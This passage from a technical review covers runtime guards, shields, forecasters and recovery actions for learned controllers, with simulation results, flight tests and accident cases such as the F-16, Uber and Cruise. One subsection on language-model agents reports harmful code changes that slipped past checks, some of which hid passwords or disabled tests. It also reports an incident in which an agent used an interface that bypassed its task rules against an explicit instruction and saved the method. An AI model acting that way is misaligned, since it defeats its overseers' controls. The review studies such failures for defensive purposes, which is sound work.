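The second rule needs little more than a counter, so engineers can verify the program completely. At ten readings a second, the counter goes up by one for each reading out of range, returns to zero after a normal one, and triggers the alarm at 20.

However, waiting reduces the safety margin. An aircraft that points 10 degrees off course for ten seconds at 5 m/s moves 8.7 metres sideways. That could be acceptable if the aircraft must stay within 40 feet (12 metres) of the centreline, the limit He and colleagues used in several tests, but a ten-second wait would be far too long with a limit of five metres.

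The team chose the limits by running the aircraft in X-Plane, a flight simulator. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet of the centreline, and about half stayed within 40 feet. The success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Earlier pictures were darker than the training data, and afternoon pictures included the aircraft's own shadow. A rule about heading can't correct for this, so the aircraft also needs an environment guard that checks the light.

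Simulation also produced a rule for dirt on the camera lens. The team placed a black square at different points in the picture and mapped where it disrupted the steering. Most positions did no harm, but squares near the horizon or the front wheel could be dangerous. In operation, a conventional program finds the blocked areas and weights them by the risk on the map, and a temporal rule checks whether the problem lasts. This avoids raising an alarm for every harmless obstruction, such as an insect. But the dangerous areas depend strongly on how the network was trained, so engineers would have to redraw the map after retraining.

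He and colleagues measured how often the aircraft completed its run within the limits, but not how often the monitor missed a failure or raised a false alarm. Their study therefore shows how to get rules from simulation without establishing how well the finished guard works.

### Shields that replace unsafe actions

A shield checks each action a learned controller chooses before the system carries it out. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a rule that assigns a set of permitted actions to every state. If the controller chooses an action outside that set, the system takes a permitted action instead. A controller trained by Q-learning, which scores every action, can use the permitted action with the highest score. Unlike Simplex, which hands control to a backup controller, a shield replaces only the individual action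 and leaves the learned controller in control.

Engineers usually need a Markov decision process to build a shield. This is a model that lists the possible states and actions and the probability of each result. A program uses the model to calculate the risk of every action, meaning the chance of an eventual accident if the system behaves as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits actions whose risk is below a threshold.

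*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent that crosses a slippery floor beside lava in a simulated grid, using risk thresholds of 1 and 0.1 per cent. If each move had a 5 per cent chance of sliding the agent one tile towards the lava, the risk would be at least 5 per cent on the tiles next to the lava and about 0.25 per cent one row further away, where the agent would have to slide twice. The 1 per cent threshold would permit that second row, while the 0.1 per cent threshold would keep the agent further away.

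Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole journey. If the agent makes 100 moves along the second row, each move passes the 1 per cent check, but the chance of falling into the lava at some point is about 22 per cent. To limit the risk of the journey, engineers have to set a much lower threshold or calculate the risk of the controller's whole strategy.

The result also depends on the probabilities in the model. An agent that slips on 10 per cent of its moves has a 12 per cent chance of making 20 moves without slipping, which would suggest a slip rate of zero. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that shields built on single estimates like this can violate their safety requirement. Its method considers every set of probabilities that reasonably fits the data and permits only strategies that are safe under all of them. The shield is strict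 at first and becomes less so as the agent collects data. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent learning the probabilities as it acts may need to try forbidden actions to find out whether they are safe.

Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, tested shields that update their model during operation, using simulated traffic lights that changed every 20 seconds. After 500 seconds, 65 per cent of arriving cars began to come from one road, and long queues formed. The shield updated its model every 500 seconds and could override the lights to balance the queues. Each override carried a penalty, so that the shield would interfere only when the benefit was large enough. Shields with a high penalty started to act later, but all of them eventually cut the total waiting time by orders of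 magnitude. Shields at six junctions in a simulation of Helsinki had a similar effect when the team blocked part of a highway.

These results show that a shield can adapt to new conditions, but they are weak evidence about safety because the controllers were conventional and the shields improved traffic flow rather than preventing accidents. Pranger and colleagues also gave up some caution to make the shields fast to compute. An earlier method assumed the controller might issue the worst possible commands, and took 632 seconds to compute a shield for queues of up to nine cars. Their method estimates how the controller usually behaves, and took 0.16 seconds. However, a sudden change in the controller can make the shield's calculations wrong until the next update.

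### Forecasting a violation

A rule that checks only the current state may raise the alarm too late. Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024), in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, trained neural networks to predict whether a vehicle would break a safety rule in the next three seconds. They predicted violations by the whole vehicle, rather than wrong outputs from its learned components, because a wrong output can be harmless. For example, a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a lorry is still safe if it keeps its distance.

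The method starts with a safety metric, which measures how close the vehicle is to breaking a rule. For an aircraft that must stay within five metres of the centreline, the metric is its actual distance from the line minus five, so a negative value is safe. The forecaster receives recent values of the metric, recent outputs of the vehicle's own network, and conditions such as cloud cover. It predicts a range of possible values of the metric for each of the next three seconds.

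Suppose the aircraft is 4.2 metres from the centreline, so the metric is −0.8. The middle forecast for three seconds ahead might be −0.3, which is safe, with a predicted 0.5 per cent chance of a value above 0.2. A guard that uses the middle forecast would not raise the alarm, but a more cautious guard that uses the 99.5 per cent level would.

The team tested four forecasters on two simulated systems. One was an aircraft in X-Plane that used an open-source network to follow the centreline, with 1,996 scenarios of about 200 seconds each. The other was a car in the Udacity driving simulator, with only 175 short episodes. The table gives the results for the best forecaster, the Temporal Fusion Transformer.

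| Rule | Violations predicted, middle forecast | Alarms that were correct, middle forecast | Violations predicted, 99.5% level | Alarms that were correct, 99.5% level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft within 5 m of the centreline | 98.5% | 99.3% | almost 100% | 92.4% |
| Aircraft's heading within 5° | 61.8% | 80.4% | 93.2% | 30.8% |
| Car within 5 m of the centre of the track | 62.7% | 88.0% | 98.5% | 60.5% |

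The cautious setting catches many more violations of the second and third rules, but more than two thirds of its heading alarms are false. It missed only about 17 of roughly 49,000 centreline violations, but that figure probably makes the early warning look better than it is. In many runs, the aircraft's network followed an imaginary line more than five metres from the real one, so the aircraft stayed outside the limit for a long time, and it is easy to predict that it will still be outside three seconds later. A score for only the moments when the aircraft was still within the limit would be more informative.

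The lead time is also short, at three seconds. Sharifi and colleagues chose it because a person needs at least that long to take over a car at 30 miles per hour. A person who takes all three seconds to react has no time left to correct the vehicle's course. An automatic recovery that starts within half a second would have 2.5 seconds to do so. Accuracy generally fell when the team extended the forecast to 12 seconds.

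The best forecaster needed about two milliseconds per prediction on a data-centre processor rather than vehicle hardware. It is itself a neural network, so it can't support the main safety claim. The method already requires the vehicle to measure its true position, for instance by satellite, so a simple range check on that position could back up the forecaster and would be much easier to verify.

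### Rules for language-model agents

Some language models now work as agents, using other software to do things such as edit files or prepare a medication order. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) proposes a "runtime assurance contract" that sets out what an agent may do, what evidence it needs and what happens when a check fails.

The contract marks each proposed action as allowed, forbidden or in need of human review. The agent may act only if every mandatory check passes, and an unknown result counts as a failure. Each step records the data, rules and software versions it used, and a reviewer's approval becomes invalid if any of these change before the action. The fallbacks are to try again, switch to another component, ask a person, wait or stop. For example, if a patient's medication list is out of date, the agent has to refresh it and then get a clinician's approval. If no qualified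 reviewer is available in time, the agent waits or stops.

With separate checks, a good result on one cannot make up for a failure on another. Zabolotnii contrasts this with a software vendor's published example, which adds up three weighted risk scores and blocks a message if the total reaches 0.6. A message that is 85 per cent likely to be a request for someone's password scores only 0.38 if the other risks are zero, so it gets through. For yes-or-no signals, Zabolotnii proves that a weighted sum matches separate checks in every case only if its threshold is no higher than the smallest weight.

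In the main test, a coding agent proposed changes to files. Zabolotnii built 87 harmful changes and 87 harmless ones, fixed gaps that the first run revealed, and ran the test again. A model from another company then wrote a second set, with 79 harmful changes, without seeing the checks' code or any results.

| Decision rule | Harmful changes let through, first set (87) | Harmful changes let through, second set (79) |
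|---|---|---|
| Separate checks | 7, then 0 after the fixes | 35 |
| Weighted sum, published settings | 80 | 78 |
| Weighted sum, best settings | 7, then 0 after the fixes | 35 |

The second set is the better test, because Zabolotnii had fixed the checks using the first. Some of the 35 were faults in the test or changes that the detectors were never meant to catch. Excluding those, the checks let through 16 of 62, or 26 per cent, including passwords split across several lines and settings that stopped a program's tests from running. No decision rule can respond to something that no detector reports, as with the car that perception misses. All the cases were artificial, as were those in another test, where the contract gave the right result for all 72 proposed actions, but so did a separately written program that enforced the same policy.

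A permitted region is harder to define for an agent than for a car. The following-distance rule uses a gap, two speeds and four assumptions, but nobody has a comparable formula for "improve this program". A change to a test file might repair the test or stop it from finding a fault, and the agent's write permissions allow both. Whether an action is acceptable depends on its purpose and on what happened earlier in the task, which are harder to measure than a car's position.

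An agent can also find a route that the rules don't mention. Zabolotnii describes a reported incident in which an agent found an interface that bypassed the rules of its task, used it despite an explicit instruction not to, and saved the method for later. A geofence does not have this problem, because a drone has to cross the boundary whichever way it leaves. Stopping is also not always a safe recovery for an agent. Zabolotnii warns that blocking an action can do harm, for instance by delaying a patient's care.

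## Simulation and flight tests of guards joined to a recovery action

A guard that detects nine out of ten errors may not prevent nine out of ten accidents. Some errors are harmless, such as missing a pedestrian who is walking away from the road. Some alarms come too late for the brakes, some recoveries fail, and false alarms can also cause accidents. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024), a survey of guards for learned perception, cites work in which tests of a network by itself gave more optimistic results than tests inside a simulated vehicle. Several safety violations appeared only in the simulation.

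### Three measures for the whole system

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, judge a guard by what happens to the system after the network has given its answer. They give each situation a safety score and a mission score, and average both over the situations the system is likely to meet. Three measures follow:

- Safety gain is the safety score with the guard minus the score without it.
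- Residual hazard is the safety score that a perfect network would achieve minus the score with the guard.
- Availability cost is the mission score without the guard minus the score with it.

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unguarded network.

Suppose engineers simulate 20 drives, each once with the guard and once without it. A drive scores 1 for safety if nobody is hit, and 1 for the mission if the car arrives.

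| Drives | With the guard | Without the guard |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | No alarm, car arrives | Car arrives |
| 2 | False alarm, car stops safely | Car arrives |
| 1 | False alarm, car stops and the car behind hits it | Car arrives |
| 3 | Detector misses a pedestrian, car stops in time | Car hits the pedestrian |
| 1 | Detector misses a pedestrian, alarm comes too late | Car hits the pedestrian |
| 1 | Detector misses a pedestrian, no alarm | Car hits the pedestrian |

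The guard raises the number of safe drives from 15 to 17 out of 20, so the safety gain is 2/20, or 0.10. A perfect detector would make all 20 safe, so the guard's residual hazard is 3/20, or 0.15. The car arrives 12 times instead of 15, so the availability cost is also 0.15. In a detection test, the guard would score 80 per cent, because it catches four of the five missed pedestrians. Collisions fall by only 40 per cent, from five to three, and the guard causes one of the three. If it caused three more, the safety gain would be negative.

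The scores depend on a judgement about what matters. In this example, a bump from behind scores as badly as hitting a pedestrian, but designers could reasonably score them differently.

### What changes when researchers count accidents

Guerin and colleagues applied the measures to three tasks. The first had no recovery action. A network sorted small pictures, some with altered brightness, into ten kinds of object and got about 32 per cent wrong. The team compared two monitors for detecting unusual pictures, one using features from the network itself and the other using features from a separate autoencoder. The published scores imply that the first monitor rejected 23 per cent of both the wrong and the right answers, so it did no better than rejecting pictures at random. The second rejected 57 per cent of the wrong answers and 45 per cent of the right ones.

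The second task, run in the CARLA driving simulator, added a recovery action: the car stopped whenever the guard raised an alarm. In each drive, a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars, and a detector had to find the pedestrian for the emergency brakes. The guard checked for lost contrast, as can happen in fog, and for objects that appeared implausibly suddenly. The team ran 53 drives of 220 frames each, with 12 kinds of image damage such as smoke, sun flare and noise. They scored the same guard in two ways.

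| What the team counted | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors in single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

In single frames, the guard caught three quarters of the detector's errors and rarely interfered. Over whole drives, it prevented only half of the collisions (the figures are consistent with four out of eight), and the car lost 80 per cent of its driving time because a single alarm ended the drive. If false alarms occurred at random in 6.5 per cent of frames, the first would come after about 15 of the 220 frames.

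The loss of driving time would probably be smaller in ordinary traffic, where fewer images are damaged and a car can set off again after a stop. But the simulation also overstated the guard's safety benefit, because the car stopped from one frame to the next and the safety score counted only collisions with the pedestrian. A real car needs some distance to stop and may be hit by a car behind it.

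The third task was an emergency landing by a drone that can no longer determine its position. A network labels the ground below as road, building, tree and so on, and proposes circular landing sites. The guard rechecks each site at the camera's full resolution and rejects any that contains a road or a building. If no site is left, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute where it is.

The team tested this on 420 images, made from 70 aerial photographs and five altered versions of each. The guard removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when they scored every proposed site separately, but about a third when they scored the site that the drone would finally choose. Rejecting a good site can leave the drone with a worse one, or with a parachute descent onto a road, and for some images the guard made the outcome more dangerous. False alarms are therefore a safety problem in this task,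 and a measure that ignores them greatly overstates the guard's benefit.

### Three monitors for a landing camera

Dario and colleagues used the same three measures to compare monitors for their runway detector, which was wrong on about 20 per cent of the 2,212 test images. Their ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude, and they added two more monitors.

The distribution monitor, also an environment guard, measured each image's brightness, saturation, variety of grey levels and amount of edges. It rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images. The out-of-model-scope monitor was a health guard. The team used correct detections to build it as a range monitor on the network's last internal layer.

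The table gives the published scores for each monitor and two of the combinations. The last two columns follow from those scores.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Availability cost | Share of errors caught | Share of all images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.159 | 22.8% | 20.5% |
| Distribution | 0.041 | 0.150 | 20.3% | 19.1% |
| Out-of-model-scope | 0.040 | 0.066 | 19.8% | 10.6% |
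| ODD and out-of-model-scope | 0.074 | 0.203 | 36.6% | 27.7% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.311 | 48.0% | 40.8% |

A monitor that rejected images at random would catch a share of errors equal to the share of images it rejected. The ODD and distribution monitors did only slightly better than that, while the out-of-model-scope monitor caught nearly twice as many errors as random rejection would have.

Combining the three monitors helped, in that together they caught almost half of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds are complementary, because the combined gain is close to the sum of the separate gains. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because three monitors that rejected images at random would also catch mostly different errors, and their gains would add up in much the same way. A more informative result is that the distribution monitor, when added to the other two,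 rejected nearly five correct answers for every extra error it caught.

A second experiment suited the distribution monitor better. The team damaged the images but left the recorded flight position unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not detect anything. They used five kinds of damage at three strengths, and the table shows four of the 15 conditions.

| Damage | Network wrong | Distribution monitor: wrong answers rejected | Distribution monitor: right answers rejected | Out-of-model-scope monitor: wrong answers rejected | Out-of-model-scope monitor: right answers rejected |
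|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, strongest | 29% | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Frosted blur, medium | 39% | 16% | 22% | 16% | 18% |
| Noise, mildest | 32% | 100% | over 99% | 12% | 17% |
| Noise, strongest | 82% | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

In fog and noise, the distribution monitor detected the condition and rejected nearly everything. That is sensible when the network is wrong on 82 per cent of images, but much harder to justify in fog, where the network was still right on 71 per cent. The out-of-model-scope monitor had been the best of the three on clean images, but in the strongest noise it was more likely to reject a right answer than a wrong one. Together, the two monitors caught only 29 per cent of the errors caused by medium frosted blur.

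The guard's high rejection rate on damaged images could block the detector's output for an entire landing, because fog usually lasts for the whole approach. Dario and colleagues consider the rate acceptable because such images are fairly rare, which may be true over a year of flying but not during an approach in fog.

Whether rejecting one image in three is dangerous depends on the recovery action, but the experiment only counted rejections and did not include a recovery. An aircraft can probably do without those images if the gaps are short and evenly spread, because its other instruments can briefly keep its position estimate up to date. Losing the same number in a single block might force the pilot to abandon the landing. The availability cost would be the same in both cases, since it counts only how many images are rejected. Even on this measure, Dario and colleagues conclude that the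 monitors reduce availability too much for use in safety-critical systems.

### Flight tests with a drone

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested a guard in flight. In *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025) consider an air taxi that must not land while anyone is on its landing pad. A small neural network is used to detect people in images from a downward-facing camera. In October 2022 the team flew a six-rotor drone over the airfield at Cochstedt, using mannequins in place of people.

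The guard consisted of several sub-monitors:

- Four of them checked the flight against the network's ODD, which required a height of 20 to 50 metres above the ground, a speed of at most 10 m/s, a camera angle within 10 degrees of vertical and a position inside one of four overlapping geofences.
- Another compared the flight with a corridor around the planned route and timed how long the drone took to reach each waypoint.
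- An image monitor measured the four properties that Dario and colleagues later borrowed for their distribution monitor.

A switch treated the network's detections as trustworthy only if the ODD and image monitors found nothing wrong.

The drone made 12 flights along the same waypoints and took 6,993 pictures. The team deliberately broke the ODD on six of the flights. One was too low (10 metres), one too high (80 metres), one too fast (15 m/s), and one both too low and too fast. On the other two, the team tilted the camera by 45 degrees. The route monitor also found unplanned deviations. The drone took too long to reach one waypoint, did not come close enough to the last one, and then left the corridor to fly home.

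To measure the effect of the ODD checks, the team labelled 587 randomly chosen pictures by hand. Over all flights, the network found 51 per cent of the mannequins, and 74 per cent of its detections were correct. In pictures taken inside the ODD, these figures were 87 and 96 per cent.

This difference is much larger than in the runway study, where the detector did about equally well inside and outside the ODD. This must be partly because the DLR team flew far outside the limits. At 80 metres, a person appears half as tall in the picture as at 40. The flights therefore show that height, speed and camera angle matter, but not that the limits are in the right places. The team set those limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. It planned no flights between 50 and 80 metres, so a network that worked well up to 70 metres would have produced much the same result.

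Torens and colleagues measured how good the network's results were after filtering, but not how many correct results the guard discarded, so the tests don't show how much the guard reduces availability. They do indicate the residual hazard, since inside the ODD the network still missed 13 per cent of the mannequins, and the ODD checks could not warn of those misses. The drone can hover and analyse up to 15 pictures a second, which gives the network more chances to detect a person, but this helps less if the same background or posture hides the person in every picture.

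On the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. Height, speed and camera angle were all within limits, so detecting the blur was left to the image monitor. Three of its four properties hardly changed, but the amount of edges fell from at least 0.1 on flights inside the ODD without tape to at most 0.01 with it. Any threshold between those values would have separated these pictures perfectly. However, the team worked this out from the recordings, and it applies to only one kind of blur. The same four properties did badly on medium frosted blur in the runway study.

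The team had not connected the guard to the autopilot, so recovery depended on a human pilot. When the guard rejected pictures, a warning light came on and a counter showed how many it had rejected in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot could also look at the camera picture and decide whether to abort. The team did demonstrate an aborted landing with mannequins on the pad, but this showed the response to people the network detects, while a guard is needed mainly when the network misses someone.

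Several steps therefore remain untested, including how quickly a pilot notices the warning and whether the pilot then makes the right decision. The pilot also sees the ground through the same camera that feeds the network, so a dirty lens could obscure the image for both. The network and the guard ran on the same computer. Torens and colleagues deliberately left separate hardware out of these tests, although they note that it matters for certification.

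They also discuss how an air taxi that cannot land could hover and look again, fly to another pad or ask a remote pilot for help. These options can run out, and an attacker could exhaust them by causing false detections at several pads at once. A flight test of the complete system would have to include such cases, because an air taxi that keeps aborting its landings eventually runs out of energy.

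### Taxiing aircraft that can stop or change controllers

Recovery is easier for an aircraft on the ground, because it can usually brake. In 2020, Cofer and colleagues tested a guard in simulation with TaxiNet, a network that steers an aircraft along the runway's centreline. According to Torens and colleagues, the guard combined conventional image processing with position and inertial sensors to detect large deviations from the line. Ferreira and colleagues report that the recovery action was emergency braking, and that the guard kept the aircraft on the runway in every case in the test set where the network would have steered it off.

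This is the most encouraging result for a complete guard and recovery because it measures accidents avoided. But a clean record on one test set does not establish a very low failure rate. Torens and colleagues also note that Cofer and colleagues give few details of how the guard checks that the camera images are valid, which matters because part of the guard relies on those images.

Braking ends the task, so a second group at NASA looked for a milder recovery action. He and Schumann's *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* extends the rule-based monitor for taxiing that He and colleagues described in 2022. The aircraft carries two neural networks that do the same job. If the active one no longer meets its safety or performance requirements, the monitor checks whether the other can take over. The system switches to a conventional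 fallback only if neither network is good enough. The fallback keeps the aircraft safe but with some restrictions.

To decide which network to use where, the team ran the aircraft in the X-Plane flight simulator. Each run down the runway took about three minutes, so they could not try every combination of conditions. They used a statistical model to choose each new test, concentrating on conditions near the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour. One network performed well overall but had a small bias on one side of the centreline. The other was better on that side but made substantial errors far out on the opposite side.

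Both networks were nevertheless satisfactory when they steered the simulated aircraft, because the controller was robust to their errors.

The switch can phase one controller out gradually to avoid a jolt, and timing rules prevent it from jumping back and forth between controllers. He and Schumann argue that the monitor can assure the safety of the network it selects, even though nobody has assured the network itself. That claim can be no stronger than the simulations behind it. There is also some risk of circularity, because which network is better depends on the aircraft's distance from the centreline, and the networks estimate that distance. The monitor therefore needs another source for the position, and the design gives it signals from the navigation system.

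### How common such tests are, and how well they compare

Few studies appear to test a guard together with a recovery action. In most of the research that Ferreira and colleagues surveyed, the guard only raises an alarm, and researchers usually do not investigate what the system should do next. The survey gives no count, but its discussion of whole-system tests includes only a few examples, among them a simulated car, the taxiing aircraft and the drone's emergency landing.

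One reason may be that good recoveries are hard to design. The Simplex approach needs a simple backup controller, and a car that depends on learned vision may not have one that can work without it. The usual substitutes are to hand control to a person, which is hazardous when there is little time, or to brake hard, which may be unsafe on a motorway. Ferreira and colleagues think the problem deserves more attention. They also list gentler responses that try to repair the network's answer:

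- Software can remove haze or noise from the image before the network tries again.
- A backup sensor can replace a faulty one, or a sharper camera can re-examine the doubtful part of the scene.
- The system can fall back on a vaguer answer, such as "vehicle" when the network cannot tell a car from a lorry.

The last of these is attractive because a car can often stay safe without the more precise answer. It would not help with an object the network has missed altogether.

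A broader review, *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), gives numbers for a slightly different question. It covers 100 academic works and 36 documents from less formal sources, such as company websites and technical blogs.

| Type of study | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tested in a laboratory, in simulation or by mathematical analysis | 72 | 52.9% |
| Proposed a solution without evaluating it | 32 | 23.5% |
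| Evaluated in industry or with practitioners | 18 | 13.2% |
| Concepts, experience reports and opinions | 14 | 10.3% |

Even the 13.2 per cent figure overstates testing in real use, because that category includes surveys of practitioners. Of the 36 less formal documents, 22 presented a solution with no evaluation and only one reported an evaluation in industry.

We cannot use these shares to estimate how often researchers test a guard together with a recovery. Naveed and colleagues left out papers that only described a detection method and papers on adapting a system to deal with problems at runtime. Only about a quarter of the academic works concerned physical systems such as vehicles and robots. For much of the other software, an alarm is a message to an engineer, who may retrain the model days later, rather than a trigger for a recovery that has to work within half a second.

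The results are also hard to compare. Ferreira and colleagues blame the variety of test data and measures, and call for a common benchmark. Using the same measures would not be enough, because in the pedestrian test the availability cost of one guard on one set of drives was either 0.065 or 0.800, depending on what the team counted. Nor does the 0.311 from the runway study show that the runway monitors interfere less than the guard that scored 0.800, since 0.311 is a share of single images and 0.800 is a share of driving time after a stop that the car could not undo.

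A fair comparison of guards would need to use the same primary component, situations, recovery action and scores. Guerin and colleagues doubt that an evaluation can be independent of the model and the application, since a monitoring method that works with one network may do worse with another. A benchmark could still show which of two guards is better for a particular drone or car. Ferreira and colleagues write that certification also requires establishing how perception errors affect the safety of the entire system, which they describe as an unsolved problem.

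## Deployed systems and accident reports: how guards and recoveries have worked in service

The F-16's ground-collision guard, Auto GCAS, is conventional software that monitors a human pilot. It entered service in late 2014 and has one of the longest public records of any guard that can take control of a vehicle.

### How the F-16 guard works

The guard predicts the aircraft's path from its position, motion and performance, and compares that path with a map of ground heights stored on board. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and the pilot doesn't react, an autopilot rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet before the guard recovered it, while the instructor shouted over the radio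 for the student to pull up.

This is a behaviour guard on the whole vehicle, and its permitted region is unusually easy to define because hills don't move and surveyors can measure them years in advance. The guard doesn't have to recognise anything or predict what another driver will do. It also needs only one recovery, because a fighter has enough thrust to climb out of almost any dive the guard detects in time.

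Other aircraft are harder to protect. The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes open-source guards for civilian aircraft, explains that in slower, less powerful aeroplanes the guard has to choose between at least three manoeuvres: a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn.

Their autopilots also pull up more gently. Level flight already takes 1 g, so a 5 g pull leaves 4 g to bend the path upwards, while a 2 g pull leaves only 1 g. At the same speed, the gentler pull needs about four times the height and has to start earlier, when the pilot may still have the situation under control. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, report a partial solution from 53 test flights with a civilian aircraft. When the guard could choose between several escape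 paths, it could keep needless interventions rare with a gentler pull than engineers had thought necessary. The flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the experimental software.

### What counts as a save

Before the F-16 guard entered service, test crews recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure. If those pull-ups were independent and typical of real emergencies, engineers could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 500 would fail. The pull-ups may not have been typical, however, because the crews were testing the guard on purpose, in aircraft that were presumably working properly.

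The count of saves in service has grown over the years and depends on who is counting.

| Source of the count | F-16s saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|
| Airman Magazine, 2016 | 4 | 4 |
| Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), latest save July 2020 | 10 | 11 |
| AFRL, later page | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin, undated | 12 | 13 |

The laboratory's figures come from AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* and an earlier AFRL notice. The highest count comes from *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. In 2016 the Air Force expected the guard to save 10 lives over the F-16's remaining service, and it has already saved more than that.

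Counting a save means judging what would have happened without the guard. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that the Air Force Safety Center credited the guard with three saves of another fighter, the F-22, while Lockheed Martin accepted only one, based on a separate review within the Department of Defense.

In one of the disputed cases, in 2016, the guard never took control. A disoriented pilot was descending at 9,400 feet per minute when an alert sounded at 1,540 feet, about ten seconds from the water, and the pilot then recovered the aircraft. The Safety Center counted this as a save because, without the alert, the pilot would probably have hit the water or gone below the 1,000-foot floor. A sceptic could reply that the pilot still had time to check the altimeter and recover without the alert.

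Saves are also harder to judge with the F-22's version, because it uses a fixed minimum altitude that the pilot sets beforehand, while the F-16's follows the terrain. An F-22 can drop below its fixed minimum without being close to a crash.

Even in F-16 saves, the guard and the pilot sometimes both contribute to the recovery. Popular Science reported that in two cases from 2020, pilots who had passed out woke during the pull-up and helped to complete it. The Safety Center still credited the guard with saving their lives, which is reasonable because the guard had begun the pull-up while they were unconscious.

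The absence of crashes is better evidence than the number of saves, because counting saves requires someone to decide what a particular pilot would have done without the guard. According to Lockheed Martin, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground had caused 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. The FAA VAIL project reports no such accidents in the more than eight years since the guard was installed.

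### The F-16 that lost its guard and its horizon together

On 6 May 2023, an F-16 with the guard on board crashed in South Korea less than three minutes after take-off. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* traces the accident to a partial loss of electrical power about 11 seconds into the flight. The aircraft was in cloud, so the pilot depended on the instruments. The main horizon display kept moving but became wrong, and the standby display disagreed with it. The pilot became disoriented, came out of the cloud too low to recover, and ejected about 700 feet above the ground.

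Engineers built the guard for exactly this situation, in which a disoriented pilot is descending in cloud. But the same power loss had cut off the navigation data the guard needed. This common-cause failure left the aircraft without its recovery action.

Switching the guard off was probably still the right response. If an aircraft is upside down but its sensors report that it is upright, pulling up will fly it into the ground. The FAA VAIL project gives this as a reason for such a guard to inhibit itself whenever it can't verify the aircraft's attitude.

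The failure of the health checks was more avoidable. The aircraft's systems warned that the guard had failed, but not that the navigation and attitude equipment had. About 69 seconds after the power loss, the displayed pitch jumped up by 18.2 degrees in less than a second while the pilot was commanding the nose down. A simple behaviour check comparing the display with the pilot's controls might have caught the contradiction. The pilot's training had covered instruments that froze or failed, but not instruments that kept working and showed wrong readings.

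### The Airbus that disregarded a low-fuel warning

In February 2005, a failure in a health check left an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London with too little fuel in the tanks that fed its engines, although it had plenty in other tanks. One engine lost power and another began to falter before the crew diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely.

The aircraft had two computers that moved fuel between tanks, and the one judged healthier was in charge. On this flight, that computer had a fault that stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. An independent device measured the fuel and could detect that the level was low. Littlewood and Rushby explain that the warning computer ignored this device's alarm unless both fuel computers had failed, and the aircraft's definition of health did not count both as failed.

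The official incident report doesn't explain that rule. Littlewood and Rushby suggest it was meant to prevent false alarms, because a working fuel computer has more sensor data and can judge the level more accurately. If so, the designers accepted a serious risk to avoid a minor nuisance. A false low-fuel warning would have made the pilots work through a checklist, but the missed warning let an engine run dry.

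The backup took its own measurements but still failed, because its alarm depended on the same mistaken health assessment. Investigators recommended that the backup always be able to trigger the warning. Littlewood and Rushby would also change the guard to check a rule for how fuel should be distributed between the tanks. This check could have raised the alarm much earlier in the flight and would rarely raise a false one.

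### Uber, 2018: no check on changing labels, and a delayed recovery

In March 2018, a test car run by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away and travelling at about 44 mph.

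The software then kept changing the object's classification between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. After each change it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so it never recognised that someone was steadily crossing the road.

With the figures from the fog example (half a second of delay and braking at 5 m/s²), the car needed about 49 metres to stop. It was that far from the point of impact roughly 2.5 seconds before the crash. A behaviour guard that raised an alarm when an object's label kept changing would have had about three seconds to act. It would not have needed to know which label was right, because slowing down was safe for all of them.

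The recovery failed as well. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but Uber had programmed it to wait one second before any emergency braking, so that the car would not brake hard for false alarms. By the end of that second, braking could no longer prevent the collision, and the car only sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The human operator, who was the last remaining recovery, had been looking at a phone.

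### Cruise, 2023: the wrong recovery

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres.

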